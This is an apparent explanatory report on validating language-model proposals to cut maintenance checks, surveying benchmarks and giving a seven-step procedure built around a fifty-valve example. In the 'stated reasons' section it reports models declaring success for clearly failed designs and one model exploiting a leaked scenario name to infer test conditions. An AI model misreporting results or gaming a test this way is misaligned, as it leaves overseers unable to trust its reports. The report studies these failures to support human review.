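Alaska Airlines' 1996 review of its C checks left out end-play readings that were within the limit. A language model that reads maintenance records can miss evidence in the same way, and so can the engineer who approves its proposals. Most tests of how well models and people notice missing evidence come from medicine, computing and artificial puzzles, so their scores are only a rough guide to performance in maintenance.

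### Finding a gap in a text

The simplest test gives a model a complete text and a copy with pieces removed, and asks what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) did this with poems, number sequences and code changes, removing about a tenth of the lines. The best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%. When the researchers added lines to the poems and code instead, the three models they tried scored at least 86%. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to find rare gaps.

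Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the models' attention mechanism, which links each word to other words in the text but has nothing to link to where text is missing. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

Part of this weakness has since disappeared. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun with a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6% on the poems and 100% on the numbers, but only 23% or 45% on the code changes, depending on which of two automated methods rebuilt the test.

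A maintenance reviewer has no complete copy to compare with. A closer match is medicine, where some clinics use AI to write up consultations and a second model to check each note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They tested eight setups of the checking model, all without extended reasoning, and measured how often each rated the flawed note below the clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The setups scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was a missing fact.

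Even this is easier than reviewing the fifty shutdown valves, because the transcript contains the missing fact. If a technician frees a stuck valve and writes only "tested OK", no document records that it was stuck. A model could at most point out that the note omits the valve's as-found condition.

### When "no record" means "no"

A model that finds no failures in a set of records has to decide whether the records would have contained them. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,500 pairs of cases. In one pair, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model gets the same list of titles both times, none with the phrase. The answer is no if the list is the official index of all titles, but unknown if it is only the top 20 results of a keyword search.

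Three fairly small models often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown":

| Model | Plain question | Rule explained | Rule explained, with step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 45% | 25% |

Explaining the rule helped much less when a model had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. Under the four main prompt styles, the models got at most 28% of those cases right, and Gemma usually got none right.

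Maintenance files often omit evidence without any warning. For example, a complete file of corrective work orders can leave out the failures found in scheduled tests. Larger models may be much better at noticing such gaps, but Min and colleagues didn't test any.

### Learning from the survivors

Records can also mislead when they leave out some of the equipment. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a game based on the survivorship effect. Each model designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts. It can see the damage only on earlier drones that survived. It can then send out 200 drones, in up to ten batches, before submitting a final design.

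In one group of scenarios, many drones survive because their antennas are broken, since a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Someone who sees only the surviving drones, most of which have damaged antennas, might mistakenly decide to strengthen the antenna. The pressure transmitter records had a similar gap because they left out the scrapped units.

The best model's drones survived 68.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for designs that gave every part the same high protection and 78–85%, depending on the scenario, for the best possible designs. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% on its ordinary setting and 65.4% on its highest. When Chen and colleagues removed the selection bias from the data, the average score rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. Stronger models released since then may do better.

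Tests of whether models can separate cause from correlation have had mixed results. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time were misled by confounding, where a third factor produces a misleading link between two others. But in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored almost perfectly at identifying causal links from descriptions of the variables, while weaker models tended to report causes that didn't exist. The GPT-5.2 result is encouraging for the part of an FMEA that lists the known causes of a failure, but less so for deciding whether an inspection caused a clean record.

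High scores can also be misleading. Current models often get more than 90% on CLADDER, a popular set of computer-generated puzzles about cause and effect. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted from the puzzles the background conditions and the description of what causes what, which a solver needs to work out the answer properly. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They think the models had probably learned patterns in how the puzzles are written. A simple statistical classifier trained on surface features of the text got 87%.

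### How the request changes the answer

A model asked to find savings in a maintenance programme may give a different answer from one asked to assess the risks. Experiments with other changes of wording suggest the effect could be considerable. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight human-like biases and found biased answers in 17.8–57.3% of situations. Larger models and more specific prompts reduced the bias. *CogBias* (2026) gave three models each question with and without a biasing feature, and found a bias rate of 19.8% on questions of judgement. On another group of questions, the models chose the first option 78.1% of the time, against 36.8% expected by chance. If that carries over to maintenance, a model's advice could depend on whether the options are listed as "drop, extend, keep" or "keep, extend, drop".

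The clinical notes are a more relevant example. When Fox and colleagues asked the checking model only whether the transcript supported the note, it flagged 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact. When they also asked whether anything important was missing, it flagged 40.3%. But it also flagged more of the perfect notes, up from 8.9% to 31.8%. The added question mostly made the model flag more notes of both kinds, and barely improved its ability to tell them apart. Similarly, a model told to look for unnecessary checks would presumably flag more checks, including some that are necessary.

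One study of altered questions does come from maintenance. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multiple-choice questions about which sensor reading would reveal which failure in pumps, turbines and other machines. It answered 88.0% of new questions correctly, but scored only 43.1% and 40.8% on two altered versions of the test, with changes such as shuffled options and rewritten questions. Some of the changes also made the questions harder, so wording may not explain the whole drop, and current models are far stronger than this one. Still, a company that trained its own small model and tested it only on questions in the familiar format would have badly overestimated the model's ability.

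### Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

An engineer may not be able to catch a bad proposal by reading the model's reasons for it. In the drone game, each model had to write a report explaining its final design, and other models that graded the reports gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. In one group of scenarios, two sessions reached a near-optimal design, but neither report got any credit for explaining why it worked. In 39 sessions, the model declared success for a design that had clearly failed.

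Some reports had the opposite problem and drew on information the model should not have had. A leak in the game's software had exposed the names of the scenarios, and one name included the words "trap" and "shift". From that name alone, a model worked out that conditions would change between the trial flights and the final test. It wrote this inference in its working log, so a reader of the log could have noticed it. The researchers fixed the leak before they collected the main results.

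A model that proposed annual valve tests could likewise use general knowledge of valves to write a convincing paragraph about why such valves rarely stick, and the paragraph might even be true of most valves. The engineer would learn more by opening the work orders the model cites and checking whether they support the claim.

### One mistake, a thousand valves

Suppose an operator has 20 plants like the invented one. If a different engineer reviews each plant, and each has a 10% chance of counting a freed valve as a pass, an average of two plants would end up with the wrong failure count. If one model reviews all 20 the same way, with the same 10% chance of making this mistake, the average is still two plants, but there is a 90% chance that none are affected and a 10% chance that all are.

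Separate engineers also make mistakes in different directions. One may be too cautious and another too bold, so their errors partly cancel out across the company. But engineers who trained together or follow the same company guideline can overlook the same things.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when one protection backs up another, as the high-level switch was meant to back up the gauge at Buncefield. Suppose a model misreads the records of both devices in the same way, and the company therefore tests each a quarter as often. Each device is then about four times as likely to be out of action. If they fail independently, the chance that both are out of action rises about sixteenfold.

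Asking the same model again won't necessarily help. In *SafeLLM*, Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) proposed catching invented answers about offshore wind maintenance by generating several responses and checking that they agree. A model that misreads "freed and retested OK" the same way every time would pass. Their design also compares the model's advice with a dictionary of unsafe statements, which they tried only on sentences written by ChatGPT. This comparison could catch an instruction to work on live equipment, but "test the valves every 12 months" doesn't sound unsafe, even though the tests it leaves out make it dangerous.

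Using several different models helps more, but the gain is limited when they miss the same issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a test in which 11 models looked for 717 known issues in research papers. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found 77.4% of them, and all 11 together found 90.0%. Every model missed the other 72, only one of which was serious. The models' misses clearly overlapped, because 11 models that each found just 30% of the issues would together miss only about 14 (717 × 0.7¹¹) if their misses were unrelated.

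A shared mistake is at least easier to correct once someone finds it. The operator could change one instruction and rerun the review for all 1,000 valves, instead of asking 20 engineers to start again.

### The engineer who signs off

Companies that use these tools say that experts review the recommendations, but reviewers may accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that the researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Unlike the models, they did about as well on omissions as on wrong statements.

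This was a different task in a different field, and the catch rate alone doesn't show how much automation bias contributed. The physicians might have missed just as many errors in a colleague's draft. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat an expert's signature as proof that someone has found the problems.

A large number of proposals makes thorough review harder. Suppose a model proposes 600 changes and the company wants decisions in eight weeks, about the time Wood says it takes. Two engineers who each spend 30 hours a week on the review would have 480 hours in total, or 48 minutes per proposal.

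The proposal for the fifty valves is based on 2,000 notes. An engineer who reads 30 notes an hour would need 67 hours to finish them. In 48 minutes, the engineer could read 24 notes and would have about a 7% chance of seeing any of the six that mention a stuck valve. Spending four hours on every proposal would take ten engineers instead of two, and would still be very little time compared with the nuclear reviews at Callaway.

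If 30 of the 600 proposals were unsound and the engineers caught a third of them, as the physicians did at their best, 20 would be approved. The engineers would also get used to approving, because 19 out of every 20 proposals would be fine. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes the same difficulty. There are so many notes that doctors struggle to check them properly before signing off, but finding what the notes leave out is still mainly a human job.

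### Putting the model to work on the other side

The engineers can't read every note in the time available, but a model can. It could read all 2,000 valve notes for roughly $45, at the wind study's price of about two cents a record. The company can then ask it for evidence against the cut.

Fox and colleagues got better results when they replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with specific ones. The model listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and neither could handle a fact that the note restated elsewhere.

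They also gave a physician ten notes on which the step-by-step version and the best ordinary checker disagreed. Without knowing which of the two had given which verdict, the physician agreed with the step-by-step version all ten times. That is encouraging, but the physician was one of the paper's authors and ten notes is a small sample.

For the valves, a specific question would be "Did the valve close on the first command, before anyone touched it?", with "yes", "no" and "not stated" as the possible answers. If many of the answers were "not stated", the engineer would know that the clean record gives little evidence about the valves' as-found condition.

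Models can also write a rule for ordinary software to apply. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind the drone game) asked models to pick out every word on a list that met some condition, such as containing a double letter. The models left many out, but they scored about 0.99 out of 1 when asked to write the condition as a short piece of code. Extended reasoning also closed the gap on this task for GPT-5.1. Technicians describe a stuck valve in too many ways for one rule to find them all, but a search for "freed", "worked loose" and "second attempt" would be a good start.

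The same study shows why having a model review a finished list isn't enough. Fairly small models caught items the researchers had added to a list six to seven times as often as they caught items the researchers had removed. An FMEA that leaves out a failure mode might therefore pass such a review even if the model would recognise that failure mode when asked about it directly.

A company can also ask a model to argue for keeping each check. Min and colleagues tested something similar when they asked models to review their own answers. Qwen's share of unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 9%, but it needlessly answered "unknown" 42% of the time, up from 13%. Gemma's share of unjustified "no" answers rose from 45% to 52%. A model told to argue for keeping checks would probably object to many sound proposals to remove them.

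Objecting too often would be less dangerous than removing too many checks, but if the model objected to all 600 proposals, the engineers would still have to review every one themselves. They need objections they can check quickly. For the valves, the model could list the six work orders in which a technician freed a stuck valve, which would take about 12 minutes to read.

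## How should a proposal to cut a check be validated?

An engineer who has read the six work orders knows that the model's failure count is wrong, but still has to decide how often the plant should test the valves. A company can decide this in seven steps, stopping as soon as a proposal fails one. The table marks a step as new if none of the industry procedures described so far requires it.

| Step | Standing |
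| --- | --- |
| 1. Find out why the check exists | Established in nuclear plants |
| 2. Sort the failure mode by visibility and consequence | Established in reliability-centred maintenance |
| 3. Trace every claim to its records | Proposed in recent research |
| 4. Audit the model's labels | Sampling comes from research; a full or targeted reading is new |
| 5. Test the method on past and altered records | New |
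| 6. Calculate the risk at an upper limit, for each change and for all changes together | Established, though the confidence level varies |
| 7. Stage the change and fix in advance what reverses it | Established, except for the random comparison group and the expiry date, which are new |

### Step 1: Find out why the check exists

A maintenance database shows what to do and how often, but rarely why. The reason may be in a law, a licence, an insurance policy, a design calculation or the report on an old accident. The company should check these sources first, as it would under NEI's method.

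The law sets some test intervals. A US federal rule, reproduced on FindLaw, requires companies to test relief valves on the natural gas feed to certain power plants at least once every 12 months, "or more frequently if operating conditions warrant". Under a rule with that wording, six stuck valves could be a reason to test more often.

Someone should also check the current text of the rules, because they change and a model's training data may predate the latest version. A separate rule, on production safety system testing, changed in the two weeks before 11 August 2026, according to the US government's online text (eCFR, *Production safety system testing*).

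Failing to find the reason for a check doesn't justify dropping it. The company can ask long-serving staff and, if they don't know, assume that the check guards against the most serious failure it could detect.

Suppose the search finds no law or licence condition that fixes the interval for the fifty valves. It does find a design calculation that allows each valve an average unavailability of 0.002, the limit the owner accepted earlier. The proposal can go on to the next step, but it must keep each valve within that limit.

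### Step 2: Sort the failure mode

Next, an engineer decides whether anyone would notice the failure in normal operation, and what it could lead to. A valve sticking open is a hidden failure that could kill someone, so the proposal needs every remaining step. A proposal needs far less validation if the failure would be obvious and have only minor consequences.

A person should decide whether a proposal affects safety, because a mistake would let a dangerous proposal skip the rest of the procedure. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by CISA, ASD's ACSC and other American, Australian and international government agencies, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in those systems. It also lists optimising maintenance schedules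 among the things language models can help with. A company can follow both pieces of advice if the model suggests changes and an engineer decides which of them affect safety.

The guidance also gives an invented example in which AI predicts failures of an industrial generator. The only risk it names for a wrong prediction is that the company replaces equipment too early. A model that proposes fewer tests can lead the company to replace equipment too late, a mistake that is harder to notice and may be much worse.

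### Step 3: Trace every claim to its records

The proposal for the valves makes one factual claim, that 2,000 tests produced no coded failure. The claim is true but doesn't support a longer interval. The engineer should replace it with the claim the company needs, that the valves closed on command before anyone touched them, and count the work orders that support it.

Raj's system for the rice plant makes this kind of checking practical. It stores each extracted statement with its exact source text, the field that text came from, and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. For verified statements, it also records who verified them and when. Nobody can edit the original files. When an AI assistant uses the system to answer a question, it is instructed to cite the work orders and say which statements are unverified.

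These details are easy to lose. When Malyi and colleagues reviewed the 101 gearbox orders, their data extract did not include the model's reasons for its labels, although the workflow had prompted the model for a one-sentence reason each time. A company should keep those reasons with the proposal.

Raj's system also writes questions for technicians, but only when a machine has failed at least twice in the same way and most of those failures have no confirmed cause. A clean record would therefore never trigger a question. The engineer should still question technicians before cutting a safety check. A question such as "What do you do if the valve doesn't move the first time?" takes a few minutes to answer and could reveal that technicians routinely free stuck valves.

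### Step 4: Audit the model's labels

In their guideline on safety systems for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) say test intervals should be adjusted only if staff report all dangerous failures. They also recommend checking every three months whether the failure reports are good enough to classify. The fifty valves don't meet the prerequisite for adjusting intervals because none of the six failures has a code. A small sample can't make up for the missing codes, though a careful reading of the notes can.

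Suppose an engineer reads 300 of the notes that the model labelled "no failure" and finds no mistakes. The formula for a clean record gives an upper limit of 3.0 ÷ 300, so the engineer can be 95% confident that under 1% of the labels are wrong. Across all 2,000 tests, 1% would be 20 missed failures. Twenty failures in 500 valve-years is a rate of 0.04 per valve per year, and at that rate the owner would have to test the valves about every five weeks.

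With the six failures that the record really contains, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 38% of the time.

The engineer can also work out how large a sample the decision needs. Annual testing meets the owner's limit only if the failure rate is no higher than 0.004 a year, which is two failures in the whole record. Three missed failures are therefore enough to make the proposal wrong. The engineer would have to read about 1,260 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. At 30 notes an hour, that would take 42 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 2,000, so reading them all is worth the extra 25 hours.

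A quicker method is for the engineer to read every note from which the model can't confirm that the valve closed on the first command, every note that contains a word such as "freed", and a sample of the rest.

The engineer can then estimate how many failures both methods missed. Suppose a word search finds four stuck valves, the model finds five, and three are on both lists. The search found three of the model's five, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all failures, the total is about 6.7. The two lists together contain six, so about one is missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same notes, and neither method can find a stuck valve whose technician wrote only "tested OK".

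The wind study shows why "no failure" labels need their own audit. Its reviewer checked 59 records that the workflow had marked as having no applicable failure mode and rejected 19 of those labels, about a third. The rate for scheduled tests could be much lower, because the wind archive began with repairs and work prompted by expected failures. The model itself assigned only 123 of the archive's 1,214 "no failure" labels. Ordinary code assigned the rest after the model classed the work as preventive or as an upgrade, so an audit of only the model's direct answers about failure modes would have missed most of the labels.

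Auditors should read each note before they see its label. Malyi and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and others in which wrong suggestions from a model could impair people's judgement. A company could also mix known failures into the audit to find out how many its engineers catch.

### Step 5: Test the method on past and altered records

A company can test a method on old data. It gives the software only the records up to a past date, collects the proposed cuts, and looks at what those checks found in the following years. The results already exist because the checks went ahead on the old schedule.

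Suppose three of the six stuck valves turned up in the first five years of the record and three in the last five. Given only the first five years, the model again proposes annual testing. In the next five years, the quarterly tests found three stuck valves. An annual test would have found each of them 0, 3, 6 or 9 months later, or 4.5 months later on average, so together the three valves would have stayed stuck for an extra 13.5 months, or 1.125 years. With one demand per valve every ten years, the expected number of extra unprotected demands is 0.11, which is more than the total of 0.05 that the owner accepts over five years.

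This test is easy to spoil. The software has to remove every note written after the chosen date, including notes added to older work orders. It also has to use the equipment list from that date, because a current list would omit items the site has since scrapped.

People must judge the later results from the technicians' notes. If the company used the model's own labels instead, the valves would pass easily, because the model would find no failures in either half of the record.

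The method also has to beat a simple rule. Suppose it would have cut 600 checks, 45 of which found a defect in the following five years. If cutting every check that had found no defects in the previous five years would have given the same result, the model has added nothing. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* is a rare study that compares predictions with what happened next. For each chiller work order, it used the previous two years of records to predict the jobs that followed. The predictions became less accurate further into the future, which is a bad sign for decisions about test intervals, whose effects can take years to appear.

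Past records can show how much longer a fault would have lasted, but not whether the valves would have stuck more often if technicians had moved them less.

The company should also alter copies of the records and run the method again. For the valves, an engineer removes the six notes about stuck valves from one copy and adds six more to another. A sound method would allow a longer interval for the first copy and a shorter one for the second. If the model counts only coded failures, it will propose annual testing for both, as it did for the original. The method then fails the test because its advice doesn't depend on the evidence that matters most.

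Altered records also get around the shortage of real failures, because the company can add as many failure notes as it likes. Suppose it adds 300 notes about stuck valves, a few at a time in separate copies of the records, and the model finds them all. The company can then be 95% confident that the model misses under 1% of such notes, a rate that would hardly matter with only six real failures. This is much stronger evidence than 300 correct "no failure" labels, which would still allow an error rate of nearly 1% across the 2,000 tests, or about 20 missed failures.

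The added notes have to resemble real ones. An engineer who invents them will probably describe a stuck valve more clearly than a technician would at the end of a shift, so copying the wording of notes from other sites is better. The company should also make changes that ought to have no effect, such as adding notes about repainted valves. It can also delete a year of tests to see whether the model reports the gap or treats the year as free of failures.

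### Step 6: Calculate the risk at an upper limit

The calculation should start from the audited failure count and allow for the chance that this count is low by luck. At the 95% upper limit of 0.024 failures per valve-year, annual testing would leave the plant with an unprotected demand about every 17 years, while the owner accepts one every 100 years.

Vatn (2006) uses a 70% limit instead of 95% to set the first test intervals at a new installation, citing the safety standard IEC 61508, and then chooses the longest interval that still meets the unavailability target. For six failures in 500 valve-years, the 70% limit is 0.016 failures per valve-year.

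SINTEF's 2008 guideline instead compares the observed failure rate with the design rate, the rate engineers assumed when they set the original interval. A company may consider doubling the interval if the observed rate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. In SINTEF's example, 800 smoke detectors had two dangerous failures in two years, compared with 11 expected at the design rate. Both conditions were met, so the owner could consider doubling the interval.

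For emergency shutdown valves, SINTEF uses an example design rate of 0.025 failures a year. The fifty valves narrowly pass on that basis, and would not have passed with a seventh failure. Their observed rate of 0.012 is slightly less than half the design rate, and the confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.024.

The guideline also has a more flexible procedure, which combines the design rate with the plant's own record. For these valves, this amounts to adding one failure and 39 valve-years to the record, which gives a rate of 0.013 failures per valve-year. Dividing the design rate by this figure and multiplying by the current interval of three months gives 5.9 months. The guideline then rounds down to the next interval on a fixed scale, so the interval stays at three months.

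Here are the longest intervals that each method allows, with the correct failure count and with the count of zero that the model reported:

| Method | Six failures | No failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's limit, best estimate | 4 months | No limit |
| Owner's limit, 70% upper limit | 3 months | 20 months |
| Owner's limit, 95% upper limit | 2 months | 8 months |
| Doubling rule | 6 months | 6 months |
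| Flexible procedure | 3 months | 6 months |

Two of the methods allow annual testing with the wrong count, but none does with the correct count. SINTEF's two methods are robust to the wrong count because they never let a company more than double the interval. They also cap the interval at 36 months, the longest time between planned shutdowns on Norwegian installations.

However, this owner can't use the six-month interval from the doubling rule, because the rule assumes that the original interval met the safety requirement at the design rate. At 0.025 failures a year, quarterly testing would give an unavailability of 0.0032, which is already above the owner's limit of 0.002.

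SINTEF has since updated its advice in *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), so a company should use the current version for a real decision. The 2008 version already warned against relying on the numbers alone. Its checklist covers whether staff recorded and correctly classified all relevant failures, whether the tests can reveal every dangerous failure, and what the manufacturer recommends. It also mentions that material may build up in the seat of a valve that normally stays open, which is a reason to doubt that the failure rate would stay the same with fewer tests.

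The company then repeats the calculation with all its proposed changes in place. Suppose a review contains 40 changes, each adding 0.001 unprotected demands a year. Each is well below the whole plant's limit of 0.01, but together they add 0.04. Two changes can also make each other worse, as the longer greasing and inspection intervals did at Alaska Airlines, so adding up the separate results isn't always enough. NEI's method therefore requires a nuclear plant to recalculate the total with every approved change in the risk model at once.

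### Step 7: Stage the change

A proposal that gets this far still depends on predictions about how the equipment will behave when tested less often. The company should therefore lengthen the test interval one step at a time and keep some of the equipment, chosen at random, on the old interval. If both groups get worse, the cause is probably something they share, such as a bad batch of grease.

A trial on safety equipment must be safe. If the plant moved 25 of its valves to annual testing and kept the other 25 on quarterly testing, it could expect about 0.019 unprotected demands a year, almost twice what the owner accepts. If it tested the first group every four months instead, the figure would be just under 0.009, which is within the limit if the best estimate of the failure rate is right.

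A trial also provides very little evidence about rare failures. Suppose 25 valves run for a year on a longer interval. At the current failure rate, the plant can expect 25 × 0.012 = 0.3 of them to stick. If the longer interval made the valves stick five times as often, the expected number would be 1.5, and there would still be a 22% chance that none stuck.

The company must decide before the trial what would end it, because people can usually find a reason to excuse a single failure afterwards. Two possible rules for the 25 valves would work out as follows over one year:

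| Return to the old interval after | Chance of returning if the failure rate hasn't changed | Chance of returning if it is five times higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stuck valve | 26% | 78% |
| Two stuck valves | 4% | 44% |

For a safety device, one failure should be enough to end the trial. This stricter rule would end about a quarter of harmless trials, but the plant would only have to run the tests it had hoped to skip. Waiting for a second stuck valve would leave a dangerous change in place more often than not.

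Technicians should also record the as-found condition and the closing time at every test. If closing times in the trial group rose clearly above those in the comparison group, the company could then return to the old interval before any valve stuck.

The longer interval should also have an expiry date. The plant then returns to the old interval automatically unless a named engineer has reviewed the results and renewed the change. Without an expiry date, a forgotten trial would become the permanent schedule.

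### The verdict on the valves

The company should reject annual testing. It should keep testing quarterly for now, or test every two months if the owner insists on 95% confidence.

It should also find out why the valves stick. If four of the six notes concern the same valve, replacing that valve may improve safety more than any change to the interval. If all six valves had the same old grease, changing the grease may solve the problem. In the meantime, technicians should record whether each valve closed on the first command and how long it took, and the database should have a code for a valve that passed only after someone freed it.

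The plant could eventually justify testing every four months. SINTEF's guideline lets a company start a new record after it redesigns equipment. If the plant redesigned the part that sticks, it could leave out the six old failures. A four-month interval meets the owner's limit if the failure rate is no higher than 0.012 per valve per year. To show that with 95% confidence, the plant would need 250 valve-years without a failure, which would take five years of quarterly tests on all fifty valves.

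### A proposal that passes

Suppose the same plant has 20 belt-driven fans that ventilate its storage buildings. A mechanic inspects the belts every month, and operators also look at them on their weekly rounds. The model proposes to drop the monthly inspection.

No law requires the mechanics' inspection. The plant's documents show that it is older than the weekly rounds and that nobody removed it when the rounds began. If a belt breaks, the fan stops, a light comes on in the control room, and a mechanic fits a new belt. The failure is evident and costs about $200. The engineer also confirms that none of the fans serves a room where batteries charge, because charging can give off hydrogen, which could explode if the fan stopped. A model that grouped the fans by type could treat a fan in a charging room like the others.

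The inspections take 40 hours and cost $3,200 a year. In five years, they led the mechanics to replace eight worn belts. Nobody knows how many of these would have broken before an operator noticed the wear, but even if all eight had broken, the cost would have been $320 a year, a tenth of the cost of the inspections.

A small audit is also enough. If an engineer reads 100 of the 1,200 inspection notes and finds no missed defects, up to 3% of the notes could still be wrong, which would be 36 more worn belts in five years. Even if all 36 had also broken, the total cost would be $1,760 a year, well below $3,200.

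The company can drop the monthly inspection from all 20 fans at once. The weekly rounds must stay, and the database should record them as the reason for the cut, so that a later review doesn't remove them as a duplicate of an inspection that no longer exists. Broken belts will appear in the ordinary repair records. The inspection would pay for itself only if it prevented more than 16 breakages a year, so the company can use that number to decide whether to bring it back.

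### Does the procedure cost more than it saves?

The effort needed for the seven steps depends on the proposal. The fan belt proposal needs about half a day, while one involving a hidden failure that could kill someone might need 100 hours. If every proposal needed the same effort, a company that hoped to finish a review in eight weeks could rightly object that the steps would cost more than the cuts save.

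Suppose a review produces 600 proposals, of which 50 concern hidden failures with safety consequences. If each of those 50 takes 100 hours to validate and each of the others takes four, validation takes 7,200 hours in total. That is a lot of work, but the North Sea project that Wood describes removed 46,000 hours of maintenance every year. The company could also make the simple changes first and collect most of the savings while engineers validated the rest.

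Monitoring after the change can vary in the same way. NEI allows plants to monitor equipment less closely if it matters less to safety. SINTEF points out that a large group of devices, such as 500 gas detectors, provides evidence faster and offers bigger savings than a small group, such as 30 valves. A company that wants to run safety tests less often would do well to start with its largest groups.

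It usually takes much less work to reject a bad proposal than to approve a good one. For the valves, six short work orders are enough to rule out annual testing. If validating a proposal would take more work than the change would save, the company can leave the check alone. The exception is a check that may be damaging the equipment or endangering the people who do it. Leaving that check alone could also cause harm, so engineers should review it first, even if changing it would save hardly any hours.
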